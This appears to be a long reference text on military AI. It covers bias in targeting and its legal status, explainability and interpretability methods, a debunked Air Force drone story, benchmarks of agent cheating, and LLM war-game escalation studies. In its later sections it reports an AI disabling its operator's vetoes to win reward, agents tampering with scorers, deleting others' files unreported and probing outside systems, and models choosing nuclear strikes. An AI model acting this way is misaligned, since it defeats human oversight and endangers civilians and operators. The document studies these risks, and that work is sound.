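An officer then approves a strike on six armed men in district B. If fighters were spread evenly among the armed men, the chance that none of the six was a fighter would be about one in three. The error is now a possible breach of distinction, the rule against attacking civilians, though the law does not treat every mistaken strike as a breach. SIPRI's experts disagreed about how specific a target profile must be, and some stressed that armies have broad discretion. In SIPRI's view, that discretion ends when a criterion is unreasonable and its errors are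 systematic and foreseeable.

Bias matters more in law than ordinary error because it is foreseeable. Nobody can predict which picture a random fault will affect, but a classifier that mistakes hunters for fighters will do so every hunting season. An officer who has been told this, or could have learned it by asking a local interpreter, can hardly call the next case a surprise. If the officer then acts on the classifier's flag without further checks, SIPRI considers it a breach of the duty to take precautions. The breach does not require intent to harm, since negligence may be enough.

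The same label distorts assessments of proportionality. Suppose the army has correctly identified an enemy commander, and 12 unarmed male guests and eight women and children are standing nearby. Analysts who count every man of military age near a commander as a fighter will expect eight civilian deaths instead of 20. An officer may then approve a strike that would have looked excessive with the right number.

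A system can undercount civilians without any assumption about men. One of SIPRI's examples is a system that estimates the number of civilians present from phone activity. If it counts two people per active phone, it will estimate 20 people from ten phones. In a building where displaced families share one phone among six people, ten phones would mean 60 people. The estimate would miss the poorest civilians.

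Surrender is even harder to recognise. SIPRI's workshop considered a loitering munition (a drone that circles until it finds a target) that would spare anyone with both arms above their head. Participants pointed out that gestures of surrender vary between cultures and that data sets contain few examples because surrenders are seldom filmed. They broadly agreed that an autonomous weapon that cannot recognise local ways of surrendering could not lawfully attack people.

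### Three meanings of one word

A statistician, an equality campaigner and a military lawyer could all call the classifier in district B biased, but each would mean something different.

In statistics, bias is the average error:

bias = average estimate − true value.

A program that overcounts the civilians in a building by ten half the time and undercounts them by ten the other half has no statistical bias, although every count is wrong. A program that always counts three too few is biased but more useful, since an analyst who knows about the bias can add three. Colijn and Podar's *Whitepaper on algorithmic bias in (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2024) uses "bias" for any flaw that makes an estimate differ from the true value, which would also cover the first program if "an estimate" means a single count. They criticised the UN draft of September 2024 for mentioning only data sets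 and automation bias. That list was too short because it left out flaws such as the faulty proxy in district B.

Bias as injustice concerns how a system treats a group, and it does not require any statistical error. An army could use an accurate classifier only over the villages of one minority, whose members would then suffer all of its remaining mistakes. Equal error rates would not make that fair. (Nor can a system equalise every error rate at once when base rates differ, as the dispute over COMPAS showed.)

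A lawyer looks for a defect in what the attacker knew, or should have found out, before the attack, whether or not a social group is involved. If a classifier regularly mistakes grain silos for rocket stores and the army knows it, an unchecked strike on a silo can be unlawful. A classifier may also be unfair to an ethnic minority without the army breaking the law, either because the army could not reasonably have discovered the flaw or because its officers caught the errors in time.

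The UN draft puts all three under "unintended bias", so one delegation can support the clause because it wants more reliable weapons and another because it wants equal treatment. That may have helped keep the clause in the draft, but it also leaves unclear what a state must do to comply.

The neutral sense of bias causes the most confusion, because a targeting system has to discriminate. The principle of distinction requires an attacker to tell fighters from civilians, and an attack that does not distinguish between them is legally indiscriminate. A weapon that attacks one type of enemy tank and ignores tractors has a desirable bias against tanks. The law permits an attacker to act on differences in status, such as membership of an enemy army, or in behaviour, such as firing a mortar, but not on arbitrary differences. The closest thing to a rule on bias is the ban on "adverse distinction",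 which forbids worse treatment because of race, sex, religion and similar characteristics.

SIPRI calls a distinction arbitrary if it meets four conditions: it leaves someone worse off, that person's situation is relevantly similar to other people's, the different treatment is based on an identifiable characteristic, and there is no objective and reasonable justification for it. A farmer and his wife in district B are both civilians who carry a rifle, but the classifier flags only the farmer, because he is a man. The army would answer that the fighters there are all men, which is a real but weak justification. If 1,000 people live in the district, a person picked at random has a 2.5 percent chance of being a fighter, and a man of military age has a 10 percent chance. Sex and age are therefore evidence, but a man flagged on them alone still has a 90 percent chance of being a civilian.

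The same kind of evidence can justify sparing someone, as when Lavender's users rejected targets who were women. The error was treating that check as sufficient.

Lawyers agree that the ban on adverse distinction protects prisoners and others in an army's power, but not on whether it also applies to choosing targets. SIPRI asks states to declare their views. Until they do, the farmer's better argument is that nobody tried to verify who he was.

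### Whether softer words weaken the law

Some lawyers think that mentioning bias in the text in these terms could do more harm than leaving it out. Kgomosotho (2025), in *New and Emerging Terminologies in Ethical AI Principles*, objects to "bias mitigation" because human-rights treaties require states to eliminate discrimination, not just reduce it. The new term turns a prohibition into a matter of degree, and a duty to achieve a result into a duty to make an effort. A government could then defend a discriminatory system by showing that it had taken steps and that the previous version was worse.

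Kgomosotho has a similar complaint about "unintended engagements". In a Pentagon directive, the term means force against people or objects that commanders did not intend to target, including unacceptable levels of collateral damage. Kgomosotho argues that most of this already has names in law, such as indiscriminate and disproportionate attacks, which the law forbids outright. A policy of reducing them to an acceptable level implies that some are acceptable. Both terms also appear outside American policy, in the working paper by the ten states that put bias on the agenda in 2024.

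The last week of the talks provides some evidence for this worry. The chair told delegates that he had deleted one paragraph, which dealt with manufacturing among other things, because some governments would not accept "shall" and "should" risked watering down existing obligations. The clause on bias had always said "should". It was in a list of measures for states to take "in addition to their legal obligations". The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots asked delegates in *Box IV* (2026) to delete those words so that the list could become binding.

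Kgomosotho overstates what the law forbids. An attack is indiscriminate if it is not directed at a specific military objective, or if the weapon or its effects cannot be confined to one. Using a weapon that usually hits tanks but once hits a tractor does not obviously meet that definition. The law also allows for reasonable mistakes by a careful commander. Kgomosotho argues that this excuse depends on human judgement, which a machine lacks, so a machine's error is never a legal "mistake". That is true of the machine, but a court would ask whether the person who launched it was reasonable to rely on it in those circumstances.

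Humanitarian law also uses the language of degree. Article 57 requires attackers to avoid, or at least minimise, incidental harm to civilians. Bruun and Bo, writing on the Red Cross's law blog about the SIPRI report, argue that reducing bias may already be a legal duty under such rules, not merely good practice, though they consider eliminating it nearly impossible. If the law required a classifier to have no bias at all, no army could use one, and human sentries would not meet that standard either.

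The two vocabularies can coexist if the drafters keep them separate. The December 2025 text still prohibits making civilians the object of an attack, in those words, and uses "mitigate" for preparations. A problem would arise if an army accused of violating the prohibition cited its preparations as a defence.

### Prohibition or better tests

Ray Acheson, who directs the disarmament programme Reaching Critical Will, told a UN side event co-hosted by SIPRI that a machine's bias might be deliberate, because someone could program a weapon to attack people with certain markers of identity. *Presentation on the Legal and Humanitarian Implications of Bias in Military AI* (Acheson, 2025) cites signature strikes, in which the United States chose targets by their pattern of behaviour, as a warning of what such code might contain. It calls the treatment of all men as militants an act of gender-based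 violence. Acheson says the largest AI companies are rejecting efforts to reduce bias, and proposes keeping AI out of military systems.

The argument exposes a gap in SIPRI's definition, because representative data would not prevent deliberate persecution and would make it more efficient. But deliberate attacks on civilians are already illegal, so a ban on AI would add a barrier without changing the rule. Signature strikes are also an awkward example, because people chose those targets and could keep doing so on the same assumptions if AI were banned. Acheson says the benefits are asserted without evidence. Public evidence is scarce, but that also makes it hard to show that software is more biased than the analysts it would replace.

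Supporters of testing can cite police use of facial recognition. The technology improved after outsiders measured its errors by sex and skin colour, and a British test found unequal error rates that the users had overlooked. SIPRI wants armies to do something similar in the weapons reviews that Article 36 requires. Reviewers would check whether the training data fit the place where the army plans to use the system and compare the system's errors across groups.

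The number of tests needed is manageable. If a system makes no errors in *n* independent trials, its true error rate is probably below 3/*n*, so 300 staged scenes without a false positive would suggest a rate under 1 percent. Testing eight groups this way would take 2,400 scenes, or 24,000 if the limit were one in 1,000. An army could hire actors to carry hunting rifles, use wheelchairs or surrender in different ways. Knowing which scenes to stage is harder. Reviewers who have never heard of the weddings in district B will not test for them, and private companies train many of the underlying models before anyone knows where an army will use them. Some officials told SIPRI that they would never buy a system without seeing its training data, but it is unclear how many governments would insist on this.

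Local data would help, but to learn how people in district B dress, travel, worship and celebrate, an army would have to watch them more closely. Both SIPRI and Bruun and Bo recognise the harm to privacy. A critical security scholar would add that the villagers have no say in the surveillance and that the army could use the same records to find more targets.

SIPRI looks to limits on use as well as testing. Most of the experts it consulted would keep AI-enabled autonomous weapons out of populated areas and limit them to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, which would rule out attacks on people. The December 2025 draft also included a recommendation to restrict such weapons to military objects, and Human Rights Watch wants to ban those that target people. Acheson and many supporters of testing therefore agree more about autonomous weapons than their arguments suggest, but they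 differ over software that advises an officer. SIPRI would allow such software if the officer has the time and the independent sources to check each recommendation. Lavender's users say they did not work under those conditions.

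## Explainable AI as an answer to opacity

SIPRI would let an officer use targeting software only if the officer can check each recommendation, which is hard to do without knowing how the software reached it. Jenna Burrell's *How the machine thinks* (2016), an article about systems such as spam filters and credit scoring, distinguishes three kinds of opacity. A company or state may keep its methods secret. The people affected may lack the technical skill to understand them. Or the model may combine so many measurements, in ways so unlike human reasoning, that even its own engineers can't follow it.

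NEC's refusal to describe its training data in the Bridges case was opacity through secrecy, and a court could in principle have ordered the company to disclose the data. An expert adviser can make up for a lack of skill, but opacity caused by complexity remains even when a skilled engineer has every file. Human Rights Watch adds practical causes, including the way sensors, classifiers and screens interact, missing documentation, and lack of time, which would make even a simple model opaque to an officer with 20 seconds per target.

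Explainable AI is mainly an attempt to deal with complexity. DARPA, the US defence research agency, ran the best-known programme from 2017 to 2021, under David Gunning. The goal was to build models that could explain their outputs without becoming less accurate, so that users would know when to trust them. In one test problem, an intelligence analyst had to decide which of a system's recommendations to pursue. Some teams built simpler models whose steps people could read. Others kept the complex model and developed ways to explain its outputs afterwards, as most AI companies now do.

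### What a heat map shows

Feature attribution, the most common of these methods, estimates how much each part of the input contributed to the output. Take the farmer's pickup truck from the start of this reference, and suppose that an image classifier gives it a score of 0.91 for "hostile". An engineer covers one part of the picture with a grey patch, runs the classifier again and notes how far the score drops. After doing this for every part, the engineer colours the picture by the size of the drop, which produces a heat map. With invented numbers, the result might be:

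| Part covered | New score | Drop |
|---|---|---|
| Pipes on the truck bed | 0.34 | 0.57 |
| Bridge in the background | 0.72 | 0.19 |
| Cab | 0.88 | 0.03 |
| Road | 0.90 | 0.01 |

(Faster methods use calculus to estimate how much the score would change if each pixel changed slightly.)

The map shows the officer that the score depends mostly on the truck's load, so the officer can zoom in on the load. The drop in the score for the bridge is a warning sign, since the bridge isn't part of the truck. The classifier may have learned to treat vehicles near bridges as hostile because many of the hostile vehicles in its training pictures were near bridges.

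But the map doesn't show why the pipes raised the score. The classifier might have classified them as rocket tubes, or it might raise the score for any long load. If the truck had been carrying real rockets, the map could have looked exactly the same. The method can also miss a cause. If the truck carried two bundles of pipes and either was enough to keep the score at 0.91, covering them one at a time wouldn't lower it.

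A worse problem is that some methods produce maps that barely depend on what the classifier has learned. In 2018 Julius Adebayo and colleagues erased what image classifiers had learned by replacing their trained settings with random numbers. Several popular methods still produced nearly the same maps, because they mostly traced the outlines of objects. An officer would have found those maps convincing, since they highlighted the truck. Other methods passed the test, so an army buying such a tool should at least ask whether its method does.

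### What a learned-feature analysis adds

Other researchers look inside the network. A neural network consists of neurons, small units that each add up weighted inputs and pass on a number called an activation. Anthropic (2023) argued that many neurons don't stand for a single recognisable thing, and cited one in the image classifier Inception v1 that responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars.

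Researchers therefore trained a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to sort the mixture out. It takes a list of activations *a*, converts it into a much longer list *f* in which almost every entry is zero, and then tries to rebuild the original list from *f*. If *â* is the rebuilt list, a common version of the training minimises

‖*a* − *â*‖² + λ Σ *f*ᵢ, with every *f*ᵢ ≥ 0.

The first term penalises poor reconstruction, the second penalises using too many entries, and λ sets the balance between them. Each entry of *f* is a learned feature and should have a single meaning if the method works.

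In *understanding and steering llama 3*, the interpretability company Goodfire used software to label features of one of Meta's language models in plain words, calculated which ones had influenced an output, and then changed them to see whether the output changed too. A circuit analysis goes further and traces how features in one layer of the network activate features in the next.

For the pickup, such an analysis might find that "open truck bed" and "long parallel tubes" together activate a later feature, "rocket launcher", which raises the hostile score. The researcher could switch off the tubes feature and watch the score fall, then show the classifier pictures of trucks carrying scaffolding poles and drainpipes. If these also activated "rocket launcher", the developers would know which objects the classifier mistakes for launchers and which pictures to collect. The analysis would help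 them much more than a heat map, but an officer with one minute could hardly use it.

Neither method shows whether this truck carries rockets, how often the classifier makes this mistake, or who labelled the training pictures and on what grounds. If analysts had assumed that any loaded pickup near a bridge was hostile, the network might have learned that assumption as a clean circuit. The autoencoder also never rebuilds the activations exactly, so its features miss part of the calculation, and a feature labelled "rocket launcher" may actually respond to any bundle of cylinders.

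### How much researchers can read in late 2026

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay published by Goodfire in October 2026, Nick Cammarata argues that most neurons are legible and that researchers can study them directly, without an autoencoder. Cammarata helped to popularise the cat-and-car neuron but now says the field misread it. According to Newsroom America's *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), Cammarata now thinks the neuron responded to a V shape that cats and cars share.

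The evidence on image classifiers is the most relevant to targeting. Almost none of the neurons in Inception v1's last layer had been easy to interpret. Cammarata retrained the model with newer design features, keeping its size and training data the same, and found that 99 to 100 percent of those neurons were now easy to interpret. Smaller versions were also easy to interpret, but their neurons stood for coarser concepts, such as one neuron for many kinds of car. This could matter for a small classifier on a drone, which might have one neuron that responds to any long object on a truck. An engineer could easily interpret that neuron, but it would not distinguish pipes from rockets.

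Cammarata estimates that about 90 percent of "neuron poles" in the open language model Qwen3-32B have one main job. Each neuron has two poles because its positive and negative activations can mean different things. Another 7 percent or so of poles have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent remain unexplained. In 2023, a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI found only about 1.7 percent of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Cammarata calls the new audits preliminary and acknowledges that the percentages depend on what counts as one job. Qwen3-32B has about 1.6 million neurons, so 2 to 4 percent would leave between 65,000 and 130,000 poles unexplained.

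Two groups published related evidence in November. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) found that neurons are sparse, meaning that only a few matter at any moment, in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to Cammarata's essay. They tested this in one model by keeping only the 320 most active of the 4,096 neurons they examined in each layer, and the model's prediction error rose by just 2.9 percent.

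In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) at Anthropic studied both what activates neurons and what neurons add to a model's output. One neuron responded to questions about two seemingly unrelated topics, a password-cracking tool and the Gospels, but in both cases it added the word "John", for John the Ripper and for the writer of the fourth Gospel. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1 percent of the time or less. Facts were still spread across neurons, and Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons to make a model get one fact wrong.

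Larger models are harder to explain. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same 2.9 percent limit to 23 open models. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each token (a word or part of a word) fell from 37.9 percent in the smallest model to 21.5 percent in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold. Anyone trying to explain one of the largest model's outputs would therefore have far more neurons to examine.

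Other researchers are more sceptical. Newsroom America reports a comment by Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center that researchers understand less than 0.01 percent of the inner workings of top models. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* (2026) reports that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind also disputes the essay. Hilton's and Cammarata's figures can both be true, because knowing what most neurons respond to is different from knowing how they work together to produce a decision. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) notes that one original aim of the research was to anticipate behaviour in unfamiliar situations. A war will produce many such situations, and a description that fits a neuron's behaviour on ordinary data may not fit its behaviour in them.

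Two of the leading teams no longer have complete explanation as their main goal. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) announced that Google DeepMind's team had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems where it could measure progress. In December 2026, Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* described a similar change at Anthropic. That team used to aim for a full understanding of the mechanisms of neural networks, but now concentrates on work likely to improve safety within 18 months, such as monitoring models for misbehaviour and finding out why it happened.

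Anthropic found that its Mythos 5.2 model was much better than earlier ones at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. This matters for any army that plans to use a language model, because an officer may take the reasoning a model writes in plain English as the explanation of its recommendation. The more a model can work out silently, the less the officer can rely on its written reasoning, and the more important it becomes to examine its internal workings. This is one of the reasons Lindsey gives for doing so.

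### Whether explanations improve decisions

An explanation can be accurate and still not help the person who receives it. In 2016, Marco Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin ran an early test of whether explanations help. They deliberately trained a bad classifier on pictures in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did, so it learned to detect snow. Before seeing any explanations, 10 of 27 students with some training in machine learning said they trusted it. After the researchers showed them which parts of each picture the classifier had used, only 3 did. The number who mentioned snow as a possible cue rose from 12 to 25. The test had no control group, and being asked twice may have made some students more suspicious, but that is unlikely to explain such a large change.

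The students had time and were looking for a flaw in the model. In a 2023 experiment by Sarah Jabbour and colleagues, 457 American clinicians used similar heat maps while diagnosing patients from written case descriptions and X-rays. Their accuracy without AI was 73.0 percent.

| AI advice | Change in accuracy, no heat map | Change in accuracy, with heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
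| Deliberately biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

One of the biased models diagnosed pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over. Its heat maps could have revealed the problem, because they highlighted features unrelated to the diagnosis, such as low bone density. But showing clinicians the heat maps recovered only about two of the 11 points they lost by following bad advice, a gain small enough to be due to chance. The clinicians were trained professionals and had more time than Lavender's users.

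Explanations can make bad advice more persuasive. Gagan Bansal and colleagues (2021) had people judge reviews and answer law-school admission questions with help from an AI assistant that was about as accurate as they were. People did better with the assistant than without it, but adding explanations did not improve their performance further. The explanations made people more likely to accept the assistant's advice whether or not it was right. This is a form of automation bias, and a targeting screen that shows a plausible reason beside every score could have the same effect.

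In 2023, Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues found a more encouraging result using mazes. Explanations made people less likely to follow the AI's wrong advice when the maze was hard and the explanation made the answer quick to check, but not when the maze was easy. This fits DARPA's conclusions at the end of its programme. Gunning and colleagues reported that users liked explanations, but that explanations improved performance only when the task was hard enough for the help to matter, and could get in the way if they took too much effort to read.

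A heat map that directs an officer to the pipes may help if the drone can zoom in on them. If the picture is too blurred to tell pipes from rockets, the map gives the officer a reason to believe the score but no way to test it.

Explanations might do more good in training, before anyone has to decide under pressure. Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Explores Whether Humans Can Understand What AI Learns* (2026) describes an experiment in which Been Kim of Google DeepMind taught chess grandmasters ideas from AlphaZero, a program that plays far better than they do. The grandmasters studied puzzles without verbal explanations and got better at solving them, but it is hard to tell how fully they understood the ideas. An army could similarly teach officers how a classifier tends to behave by showing them dozens of its typical mistakes. Chess is an easy case, however, because AlphaZero's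 moves are reliably good and a player can test them on the board.

### What commanders and courts need

Human Rights Watch bases its legal argument on foreseeability. The duties to verify targets, limit civilian harm and avoid indiscriminate attacks all assume that an attacker can predict with enough confidence how a weapon or method will perform. Humanitarian law doesn't require the attacker to understand a system's internal workings. But if the attacker can't predict how the weapon or method will perform, Human Rights Watch argues, using it against people or objects fails to meet these rules even when no civilian is hurt.

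A commander can often foresee a system's effects without knowing how it works. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone discovered its mechanism, because they had seen what it did. If an army tested a classifier on thousands of vehicles from the same district in the same season and counted the errors, its commanders would learn more about the next strike from that count than from any diagram of the classifier's circuits.

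Human Rights Watch notes that tests give only partial information, and that engineers struggle to find the source of a failure if they can't explain the output. Interpretability could help them predict failures in conditions that nobody tested, which error counts can't do. Suppose all the test images were taken in winter. An engineer who finds that the "rocket launcher" feature responds to drainpipes can predict false alarms in the irrigation season, when farmers carry pipes. As with the hunters in district B, that warning makes the mistake foreseeable, so a better explanation can increase an army's legal responsibility. This may make some armies less eager to look for one.

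A court needs records of what happened and the officer's reasons. For the strike on the pickup, the judges would want the picture as the officer saw it, the score, the threshold, the software version and the error rates the army knew about. They would also ask how long the officer looked at the picture, what other intelligence there was and why the officer thought the evidence was enough. An army can keep all of these records, or fail to keep them, whether or not anyone can interpret its software. Human Rights Watch asks states for traceability as well as explainability, and traceability seems more useful for most investigations.

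Ashley Deeks argued in 2019 that judges should help decide, case by case, what counts as an adequate explanation. A defendant, a regulator and an engineer need different explanations of the same model. But few cases about military targeting reach a judge. Zaidan's lawsuit over his place in SKYNET ended before the government had to explain how it used the scores.

Deeks's term "double black box", which became the title of her 2025 book, describes an opaque model inside a secret institution. Democracies already cope with the institution's secrecy by giving a few outsiders, such as members of intelligence committees and inspectors general, access to secrets on the public's behalf, and by relying on government lawyers to object from within. These people can do their job only if they understand what they are shown. If an agency chooses a target because of a score that its own analysts can't explain,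 a committee with full security clearance may learn little more than the public does.

In Burrell's terms, the model's complexity is hidden behind secrecy, and overseers' lack of technical skill often makes the opacity worse. Interpretability research can help only with the complexity. The farmer's family would learn nothing from even a perfect circuit diagram of the model if it stayed on a classified server. Publishing the legal rules and inviting lawsuits would not help an inspector who can't work out what the model does. Deeks therefore looks to both technical expertise among overseers and new legislation for high-risk systems, modelled on the rules that require the US government to tell Congress about covert action.

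### Amoore and the limits of transparency

Most critics of military AI want more transparency, but Amoore doubts that it would achieve what they hope. She argues that algorithms did not create the problem of opacity, because people can't give a complete account of themselves either. She takes this idea from the philosopher Judith Butler, who holds that any account a person gives of their own actions remains partly opaque. Amoore suggests that we might consider this human opacity when someone demands that the "black box" be opened.

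Experiments support her claim about people. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reported asking shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers picked the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left, and then gave reasons such as the quality of the knit. None of them mentioned position. Language models do something similar. In 2025 Anthropic's researchers traced how one of its models added 36 and 59. One set of features estimated the rough size of the answer while another worked out the last digit. When the researchers asked the model how it had done the sum, it described the school method of carrying the one.

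Amoore concludes that responsibility can't depend on a transparent explanation if neither the officer nor the software can fully explain a strike. She therefore disagrees with Human Rights Watch, which makes explainability a condition for using such systems, and with everyone who relies on a "human in the loop". She calls that person "an impossible figure", who cannot engage with all the doubts that the model has reduced to one number. She also watched the company Recorded Future pitch threat-detection software to government departments, offering "a human readable motivation" with each judgement so that officials could act on it. The explanation served to authorise action, and the results of Bansal and colleagues suggest that it might well have persuaded officials to act.

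Amoore's alternative is to make the doubts visible again. Her main example is the physicist Richard Feynman's investigation of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. NASA had put the chance of losing a shuttle at 1 in 100,000. Feynman asked the people who worked on the parts to write their own estimates on slips of paper. In her telling, the engineers responsible for the rocket seals wrote 1 in 25, and the figure for the engines was 1 in 200. The night before the launch, the seals' manufacturer had warned against flying below 53 °F, the temperature of the coldest previous launch. The next morning it was 28 °F. NASA judged the evidence on temperature incomplete and left it out, relying instead on 24 earlier flights without a disaster.

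Those 24 flights could not have justified NASA's figure. If the true risk had been 1 in 25, as the seal engineers thought, there would still have been a 38 percent chance of 24 safe flights in a row.

Amoore's example also supports the case for partial explanations. Feynman clamped a piece of the rubber seal, dropped it into iced water in front of the press and showed that it lost its resilience in the cold. He had found a fault that any engineer could confirm, without explaining the whole accident. Similarly, the students needed only a crude map of one classifier to notice the snow behind the wolves. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) at Anthropic used neurons to help an auditor find behaviours that researchers had hidden in models. Without understanding everything in the models, they also found that most of the methods they tested for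 making a model forget dangerous knowledge seemed to hide it instead.

Amoore would accept much of this, since she wants more partial accounts and objects mainly to treating any of them as final. She is also right that understanding a fault doesn't make anyone act on it. The seal engineers knew enough to give a warning, but NASA's managers launched anyway. Responsibility doesn't require a complete account, though. A court would judge those managers by the warnings they received and what a careful manager would have done about them. Similarly, a short note about drainpipes and rocket launchers could be enough to hold a commander responsible, even if nobody explained the rest of the network.

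Amoore asks whether anyone could still use Feynman's slips of paper with machine learning, where developers feed errors back into the next version of a model. An army could try by asking the people involved for error estimates. Suppose the people who labelled the pictures think 1 label in 20 is wrong, the developers think the classifier misreads 1 vehicle in 10, and the drone crew thinks it loses track of 1 vehicle in 50 and follows another. If these errors are independent, at least one of them affects about one vehicle in six, although the screen may still show a confidence score of 0.91. Amoore would probably object to combining the estimates, because that turns several doubts back into a single number. The army could meet her objection by showing all three estimates on the officer's screen, with the names of the people who wrote them.

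## Misdirected goals: a drone story and simulated war games

A system can recognise every object correctly, explain each output clearly and still do something nobody wanted if its developers rewarded the wrong thing. The best-known military example is a story about a drone, but the events in it never happened.

In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, spoke at a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London. He described a simulated drone that had to find and destroy surface-to-air missile sites, with a human operator making the final decision on each one. According to The War Zone's *Air Force Colonel Now Says Drone That Turned On Its Operator*, the drone got points for destroying missiles. When the operator told it to hold fire, "it killed the operator". The trainers then deducted points for killing the operator, and the drone destroyed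 the communication tower that carried the orders.

The story spread widely online. According to Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators*, the society published a correction on 2 June. Hamilton admitted that he "mis-spoke" and that the simulation was a "thought experiment" from outside the military. The Air Force also denied running any such simulation. Hamilton still maintained that nobody needed to run the experiment to see that the outcome was plausible.

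### Points for destroyed missiles

How plausible the story is depends on how the drone earned its points. The story implies reinforcement learning, a method that makes a program more likely to repeat whatever led to a high score. Suppose the drone gets 10 points for each missile site it destroys. On one mission it finds ten sites, and the operator vetoes four of them, perhaps because a school is nearby. A drone that obeys scores 60. If it kills the operator before any vetoes, it can destroy all ten sites and score 100. The developers wanted the drone to destroy only the sites a human approved, but they gave it points for every site it destroyed.

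This is specification gaming, and the obvious repair is a penalty. With a deduction of 50 points for killing the operator, the scores become:

| What the drone does | Points for sites | Deduction | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obeys the vetoes | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| Kills the operator | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| Destroys the communication tower | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Flies behind a hill and loses radio contact | 100 | 0 | 100 |

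A deduction for the tower would still leave the hill. If the operator would veto *v* sites worth *r* points each, an action that stops the vetoes raises the score whenever

*rv* > *P*,

where *P* is the deduction for that action. The developers have to set *P* for every such action they can think of, and it is zero for those they miss. Even the deduction for killing the operator works only on short missions. If the drone finds 20 sites and the operator vetoes eight, killing the operator gains 80 points and costs 50.

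The drone in the story identifies missile sites well, but it scores points for the wrong thing. A better sensor would make the problem worse by helping it find more sites and score more of those points. This is why technical researchers treat misdirected goals separately from misclassification.

Developers could instead award points only for sites that the operator approved, so that the drone would gain nothing by killing the operator. But its score would then rise with the number of approvals, and it could get more approvals by sending pictures that leave out the school.

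The War Zone asked why the designers in the story had deducted points for attacking friendly forces instead of blocking such attacks. If the drone needed a coded approval to fire on each site, destroying the tower would leave it unable to fire. In Hamilton's version, silence must have counted as permission, which is strange for a system in which a human makes the final decision. A lock on the weapon would have been easier to get right than the reward, though it wouldn't have stopped the drone from hiding the school.

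Another reason to doubt the story is that a program learning by trial and error has to find a trick by chance before it can repeat it. So somebody would have had to build a simulator in which the drone could kill the operator and killing the operator would stop the vetoes.

Real examples of trial-and-error learning are less dramatic. In 2016 OpenAI trained a program to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners and rewarded it with the game's score, which players earn by hitting targets along the course. The program steered its boat in circles in a lagoon, hitting the same three targets whenever they reappeared. The boat kept catching fire and never finished the race, but it scored about 20 percent more than human players on average.

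### How often agents cheat

Companies now sell agents, language models that carry out multi-step tasks on a computer, and several groups measure how often they cheat. The security company Gray Swan has tested 20 models, and its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the share of runs in which each model cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary, as Faisal (2026) explains in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in shared storage deleted a large file that another team was still using and did not report it.

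| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google) | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

The margins of error are wide. Claude Opus 5.5 also cheated in 4.1 percent of runs, but its true rate could be between 1.2 and 7.8 percent. That range is still far from the rates at the bottom of the table, so a buyer's choice of model matters a lot.

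Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) looked for cheating in its hacking tests, in which a model must find a hidden string of characters while staying within set limits. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model tested attempted to cheat some of the time. More capable models did not cheat consistently more or less often than weaker ones, which AISI attributes to differences in how companies train their models. This supports the claim in technical AI safety that making a system more capable does not correct a misdirected goal.

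A configuration mistake made one of AISI's tests impossible to solve. The model was so persistent that it ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's systems, which set off a security alert. When AISI asked models about their cheating, they described it as wrong less than half the time.

None of these tests involved weapons, but AISI names military decision-making as an area where unintended actions could have very serious consequences. Even the lowest rate would matter to an army that used an agent often. If the 0.8 percent rate applied to a military task and the runs were independent, the chance of at least one case of cheating in 100 runs would be 55 percent.

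### Language models as national leaders

The rules of a war game permit almost any action, so researchers can study what a model does when it has a free choice. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had eight copies of a language model each run an invented country for 14 simulated days. Each day, a copy could send messages and take up to three other actions from a list of 27 that ranged from diplomatic visits to nuclear attack. Another model described the consequences. The researchers did not tell the models that the world was simulated. For each of five models, they ran ten games from each of three starting points: a neutral one, an invasion and a cyberattack.

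The results from the neutral start were:

| Model | Violent non-nuclear actions | Nuclear actions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0% | 0% |
| Claude 2.0 | 0.03% | 0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 2.0% | 0.21% |
| Llama-2 Chat | 2.6% | 0.20% |
| GPT-4 base | 5.7% | 7.1% |

For GPT-3.5, 0.21 percent meant an average of 1.2 nuclear actions per game. Rivera and colleagues also gave every action an escalation score, from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for nuclear use. GPT-3.5's average score rose from 10.15 to 26.02 over the neutral games. The other models' scores mostly rose too, but many of those increases could be due to chance. All the models built up their armed forces, although disarmament was an available action.

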